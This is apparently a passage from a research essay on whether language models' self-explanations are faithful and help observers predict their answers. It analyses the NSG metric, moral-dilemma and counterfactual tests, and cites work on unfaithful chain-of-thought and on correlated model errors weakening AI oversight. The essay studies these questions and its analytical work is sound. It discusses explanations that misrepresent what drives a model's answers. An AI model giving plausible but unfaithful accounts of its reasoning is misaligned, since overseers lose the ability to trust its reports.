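The reasons a model gives also depend on timing. Models appealed more to rules when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they justified a choice afterwards. If the stated principle changes with the timing, it is unlikely to be the only thing that determines the answer.

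Models also tend to combine principles. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three models reason about moral questions in four steps, and scored how far each step drew on five ethical theories. From one step to the next, the leading theory changed 55% to 58% of the time. This may overstate the switching, since the leading theory most often got only about 35 of the 100 points for a step, so a small shift in scores could change which one led. But if several principles carry similar weight, a reader can't tell from an explanation that names one of them which the model will favor next time.

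### How the dilemmas differ from the records

The low scores may also be partly due to how Mayne and colleagues built the questions. Unlike the patient and employee records, dilemmas have no fixed features or real outcomes, so the researchers paired scenarios that had the same character types and circumstances but different numbers of each type in the groups.

Some of these changes are trivial. In one pair, the counterfactual adds a girl to the women's group and a boy to the men's. The model's explanation was that the groups were equal in number and that the car should stay in its lane, and both points still hold. A simulator would probably predict the same answer without reading the explanation. Other changes reverse the whole situation, as in the GPT-5.2 example. Because the pairs differ so much, their average is hard to compare with the average for diabetes.

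The prompt is also flawed because it tells the model to respond with one word only, then asks for a detailed explanation. Larger models evidently handle this contradiction, but it may confuse the smallest ones.

The BBQ results suggest that the pairing method does not fully explain the low NSG. In that test, a language model wrote the counterfactuals by editing concepts in the question, and the NSG was still low. However, this kind of editing can introduce mistakes. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) reports that the model editing BBQ questions often confused the two people until the researchers renamed them Person 1 and Person 2. Such mistakes matter most for Matton and colleagues' measure, which has to attribute a changed answer to one concept. They matter less in a simulation test, because the simulator and the explained model read the same edited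 question, so the test is still fair even if the edit is odd.

None of these possible causes accounts for all the results. Ties and vague principles can explain why the models' explanations help so little, but the negative scores can only arise if the answers follow a pattern that the explanations misrepresent. That pattern could reflect an unstated social preference, but the evidence doesn't yet distinguish this from a simple habit such as favoring the first option.

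### Advanced reasons and ordinary choices

Larger models' moral reasons sound slightly more advanced than those of smaller models. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. A language model graded each justification on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development. The scale runs from avoiding punishment (Stage 1) through obeying laws and social rules (Stage 4) to following universal principles (Stage 6).

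About half of human adults reason mainly at Stage 4, but 86% of the models' responses were at Stage 5 or 6. Larger models tended to have higher average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.52. However, all the averages were between 5.00 and 6.00, and a model's size group explained only 5% of the variation. The smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17, while Qwen3-32B scored lowest. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored no higher than a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned for writing code.

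Kasat and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices matched their justifications. They report the strength of the association, 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but not how often the two failed to match. Some models regularly gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in three mid-sized models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and smallest in two large reasoning models.

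These mismatches are hard to interpret because the researchers treat breaking a rule as the choice that fits the highest stages. In a dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth, nearly all models followed the rule, but a model could do so out of respect for the patient's autonomy, which is a principled reason. The published figures are also inconsistent. One table puts 10% of all responses at Stage 4, while a breakdown by model shows Stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11% of each model's responses, which is under 2% of all responses.

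In the study, each model's justifications stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas, while its choices varied with the dilemma. Nearly all models broke the rule in the trolley problem, and nearly all kept it in the doctor's case. A reader who knew only which dilemma a model faced could predict most of its choices, and learning that the model had appealed to universal principles would hardly improve the prediction. This suggests that the moral tone of an explanation is of little use for predicting behavior, but the study does not measure simulatability, since nobody used a justification to predict an answer to a new question.

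## Why a more accurate model need not explain itself better

A more accurate model can be easier to predict without explaining itself better. It gives the right answer more often, so an observer who knows the right answers will predict it correctly more often. Predictions made from its explanations will then tend to be right more often too, but this doesn't show that the explanations are better, because the observer could have made most of those predictions without reading them.

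In an invented example, two models answer the same 100 counterfactual questions. Model A gets 70 right and model B gets 90. Before reading the models' explanations, an observer who knows the subject predicts that both will answer every question correctly. These predictions match model A's answers 70 times and model B's 90 times. The observer then reads the explanations and predicts again.

| | Model A | Model B |
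|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 90 |
| Correct predictions without explanations | 70 | 90 |
| Correct predictions with explanations | 85 | 92 |
| Gain | 15 | 2 |
| NSG | 50% | 20% |

If the observer makes a prediction for every question, the third row gives simulation precision, and model B scores 7 points higher than model A. But the observer corrected 15 of 30 mistakes with model A's explanations and 2 of 10 with model B's.

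The example doesn't show that accurate models explain themselves worse. If model B's explanations had brought the observer to 96, their NSG would have been 60%, higher than model A's, but the plain gain would have been only 6 points out of a possible 10. Accurate models are easy to predict, which raises their precision and limits their plain gain. NSG avoids both problems, though one more correct prediction raises it by 3 points for model A and by 10 for model B.

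An explanation helps an observer who already knows the answers only if it helps them predict the model's mistakes. "All birds can fly" suggests that the model will probably be wrong about penguins, whereas a correct account of why eagles can fly would add nothing. The mistakes that a very accurate model still makes may also be the hardest for it to describe. For example, two parameter names misled Gemma 3 27B about a random number function, and the model showed no sign of detecting this.

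### Observers who make the same mistakes

Real observers don't know all the answers, and in most studies they are language models that make mistakes of their own. On a question with two possible answers, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and they are both wrong on a share w of the questions, then:

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2w

Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time agree on 80% of questions if they never make the same mistake, 82% if their mistakes are unrelated, and 100% if they always make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models judging the same claims. At that correlation, the two models would agree on about 86.5% of questions.

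A simulator can therefore predict some of a model's wrong answers by getting the same questions wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for the agreement that comes from both being right more often. Strong models may be easy for other strong models to predict because both are right more often and their mistakes are more alike. Explanations would then have less to add. A human who makes different mistakes might learn more from the same explanation. Neither paper tested explanations, so these points about their value are inferences.

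### Simulators that answer the question themselves

Poché and colleagues tested whether simulators behave like the observer in the invented example. The models being explained were ready-made classifiers that label movie reviews, news stories, biographies and short messages. For each test, the researchers drew 40 texts, half of which the classifier had labeled wrongly. In most conditions, the simulator saw 20 of the texts with the classifier's labels, and sometimes explanations. It then predicted the classifier's labels for the other 20. The explanations were lists of concepts, lists of influential words, or short written justifications.

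In the condition with the least information, the simulators knew only the task and the names of the possible labels. A simulator that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%, because the classifier was wrong half the time. But the simulators scored above 70% on several data sets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

Explanations had little effect on the simulators' predictions, which agreed 77% to 90% of the time between any two conditions. Lists of concepts generally added one to three points for three of the four simulators, but the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation. Written justifications did not reliably help any of the four.

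IMDB movie reviews give the clearest case. Given only the label names, every simulator matched the true sentiment of more than 90% of the reviews. But across all conditions, the simulators matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews, about what they would have scored by always giving the true label. They were predicting the sentiment of each review instead of the classifier's output. Telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed with that output generally lowered its score.

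Explanations helped most when the simulators could not easily answer without them, such as when they had to tell anger from annoyance. Replacing the label names with ones such as "Class_0" also stops simulators from answering directly, but the best explanation then just stated the hidden name, such as "surgeon". This raised scores by about 14 points over no explanation, even though it didn't describe how the classifier recognizes surgeons.

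These results apply only partly to models that explain themselves. A separate language model wrote the justifications, and the simulators were tested on new texts rather than variations on texts they had seen explained. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters, did not reason before answering, and had probably been trained on these well-known data sets. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped all five of their simulators, so simulators do sometimes use them.

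### What a strong simulator has left to gain

Even so, the stronger simulators in that study gained less than half as much from explanations as the weaker ones. The table also shows false changes, where the simulator predicted a new answer but the explained model kept its old one. Readers can calculate the NSG column from the two accuracy columns.

| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | False changes without explanation | False changes with explanation |
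|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

Explanations corrected about a third of the weaker simulators' mistakes but only about a quarter of the stronger ones', so the stronger simulators' higher starting point doesn't fully account for their smaller gains. Explanations seem less able to prevent the mistakes that stronger simulators still make. A difference in coverage may complicate this comparison, though. The published counts suggest that the figures for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash cover only explanations by GPT-5 models, while the other three rows cover nearly all 18 explained models.

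False changes probably arise because the simulator is shown two records side by side and treats the difference between them as relevant. An explanation can correct this by stating what the answer depended on. If a model predicts that an employee will leave and gives her being new to the company as the reason, a change in her education shouldn't alter the prediction.

This correction could account for most of the gain. If the explained model kept its answer on two thirds of the counterfactuals, the drop in Qwen 3 32B's false changes from 38.8% to 20.4% would add 12.3 points to its accuracy, slightly more than its whole gain of 11.9. The explanations would then not have made it any better at spotting real changes. Mayne and colleagues count the correction as part of an explanation's value, which is fair if the explanation correctly identifies what mattered. But any confident argument for the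 first answer might also persuade a simulator that the answer will stay the same. Comparing each simulator with a rule that always repeats the first answer would show how much of the gain such persuasion could explain.

### Accuracy and NSG in 18 models

The published averages for the 18 explained models let us test directly whether more accurate models explain themselves better. The table shows how strongly task accuracy, or how often a model's own answers are right, correlates with each measure of prediction. Task accuracy covers the six data sets that have correct answers, and the other measures cover all seven.

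| Measure | Rank correlation with task accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulators' accuracy without explanations | 0.73 |
| Simulators' accuracy with explanations | 0.52 |
| NSG | 0.09 |

The argument is right that more accurate models were easier to predict, but this was mostly because simulators could predict them without explanations. A model's accuracy had almost no relation to how much its explanations helped. The sample was only 18 models from five families, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

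Individual models show the same pattern. Qwen 3 32B has a lower task accuracy than Qwen 3 8B (55.1% against 62.3%) but a higher NSG (35.6% against 29.2%). Gemma 3 4B has the highest NSG of all the models with an accuracy of 52.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro has an NSG of only 28.4% with an accuracy of 67.2%.

Accuracy on these data sets is a poor measure of ability, however. The employee records are synthetic, so their "correct" answers don't describe real people. On the breast cancer records, the most accurate of the 18 models was Qwen 3 0.6B, with 75.3%, though it gives nearly the same answer to every question. The prompt states that 70% of patients had no recurrence, so a model would be right about 70% of the time if it always predicted no recurrence, and about 30% if it always predicted recurrence. Qwen 3 32B scored 31.8%, which may reflect a tendency to predict recurrence more than a lack of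 medical knowledge.

These figures therefore can't rule out a link between ability and good explanations. Exam questions with definite answers would test this better. Chen and colleagues have come closest so far, by comparing two tasks. Models were less accurate on preference questions than on factual ones, but their explanations were more precise on the preference questions.

### Confident answers and correct answers

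Mayne and colleagues pooled all 18 models and found that a model's stated confidence is a better guide to its explanations than to its answers.

| Stated confidence | Gain from explanation (points) | Model's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 | 57.3% |
| Medium | 10.2 | 58.1% |
| Low | 4.5 | 67.8% |

Explanations helped most when the model was confident, even though its confident answers were slightly less likely to be right. The low-confidence row is weak evidence because it covers only about 2% of the predictions and some models hardly ever reported low confidence.

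One possible reason is that a confident model treats one consideration as decisive and can name it. When the considerations are closely balanced, a small change in the record may alter the answer, and an explanation of the first answer gives little idea which changes would have that effect.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found a similar pattern with a measure that doesn't use a simulator. The more uncertain a model was about its final answer, the less faithful its written reasoning was to that answer, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and data sets. Unfaithfulness had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct.

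### Explanations by more accurate models

If accuracy made explanations better, a more accurate model should be able to write a better explanation for a less accurate one. Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between model families, which allows a test of this prediction. The table covers the three strongest models in each family, or both models for Gemini.

| Family of the explained model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with outside explanations | Share kept |
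|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The Gemma row is the most informative because all the outside explanations came from models with higher task accuracy than any of the three Gemma models, yet they helped simulators slightly less than Gemma's own explanations did. The outside models' greater accuracy on questions about employees or heart disease did not make up for their lack of information about how Gemma weighs the evidence.

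The last column limits how much this can show, because explanations from outside the model kept about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of what helps a simulator is therefore not specific to the model. It may be general information about which features matter, or an argument that makes the first answer seem stable. A more accurate model might well give more useful general information, particularly to a reader who doesn't know the subject. That would help the reader predict almost any competent model, so it would not show that the model describes itself well.

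### Correct answers and consistent answers

A model can be accurate without being consistent, and inconsistent answers are hard to predict. A model that always says penguins can fly is wrong every time but perfectly predictable. One that answers each question randomly, with a 70% chance of being right, is more accurate but much harder to predict.

Qwen 3 32B was more accurate than Gemma 3 27B (55.1% against 49.5%), but Gemma was more consistent, so its NSG has a higher ceiling (91.0% against 77.8%). A simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would be right about 93.6% of the time for Qwen and 97.4% for Gemma.

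With explanations, the simulators correctly predicted Qwen's answers 81.4% of the time and Gemma's 81.1% of the time. About a third of their mistakes on Qwen were unavoidable, compared with about a seventh on Gemma. A better explanation could have prevented the rest by revealing the model's usual answer.

Accuracy can lead to a higher NSG through consistency. A model that is right 95% of the time on every question must also be consistent, so its ceiling is high. But a high ceiling doesn't guarantee good predictions, and both models scored far below theirs.

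### Evidence that accuracy and faithfulness rise together

The main evidence that more accurate models do explain themselves better comes from Siegel and colleagues. In their word-insertion test, every measure of faithfulness rose with task accuracy. They suggest that faithfulness might keep improving as models scale, without any training aimed at it. Part of the trend may come from the weakest models, some of which scored below random guessing because they couldn't follow the answer format and so were unlikely to write useful explanations either. But the trend continues among larger models that can follow the format, so this can't explain all of it.

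Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, also found a link between accuracy and faithfulness, but across individual answers rather than across models. Reasoning that human annotators had labeled unfaithful led to a wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with about 30% for faithful reasoning, a figure inferred from the published detection score. A wrong answer is therefore evidence that the reasoning behind it may be unfaithful. But a model with fewer wrong answers need not have more faithful reasoning overall, since its correct answers could rest on unfaithful reasoning more often.

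Two comparisons across models found no dependable link between accuracy and faithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports that stronger models can be more accurate and still produce a substantial share of unfaithful reasoning. *RFEval* (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into models' responses to test whether their answers would follow it. A model that faithfully follows the flawed reasoning gets the question wrong. After controlling for differences between models and tasks, *RFEval* found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31.

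A faithfulness measure can even be a measure of accuracy in disguise. Lanham and colleagues proposed in 2023 that reasoning is less likely to be faithful if the model gives the same answer without it. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, noticed that weak models often repeat an answer because they favor a particular letter, such as A. They corrected for this as follows:

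normalized unfaithfulness = (share of answers that stay the same without reasoning) ÷ (share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled)

The corrected score was closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74), with more accurate models rated as less faithful. The formula makes this hard to avoid. With four options, a model that knows every answer gives the same one with or without reasoning, but picks the same letter after the options are shuffled only 25% of the time, so it scores 100% ÷ 25% = 4. A model that guesses at random scores 25% ÷ 25% = 1, and one that always picks A scores 100% ÷ 100% = 1. The score therefore separates models that know the answers from models that don't, regardless of their reasoning. Simulation precision has a similar flaw but favors accurate models.

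### When the sensible reason is the real one

Siegel and colleagues suggest that a competent model's real reasons for its answers to common-sense questions are probably the ones a sensible person would give, which would likely explain their result.

Their two examples fit this account. Changing "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy" alters the sentence's meaning, so the answer may reasonably change, and the explanation would naturally mention the word. Describing a building as "greyish" should make no difference to whether a man is outdoors, so a sensible explanation leaves the word out even when it changes the answer. A more accurate model's answers should change less often because of words like "greyish". A larger share of the words that do change its answers will then be ones that a sensible explanation mentions, and its score will rise.

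This would also explain how faithfulness can rise even though accuracy has no clear link to NSG. If a model answers for the reason any competent person would give, its explanation is faithful, but a competent observer could have predicted its answers without the explanation. The explanation still helps someone who doesn't know the subject. For people who do, explanations matter most when the model departs from the obvious reasoning, which is also when a plausible explanation is least likely to be accurate.

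Siegel and colleagues suggest separating accuracy from honesty with tasks on which a model can reach the highest accuracy only by using information it has been told to ignore. The more accurate model would then have more violations to disclose, and its explanation would be faithful only if it said that the model broke the instruction.
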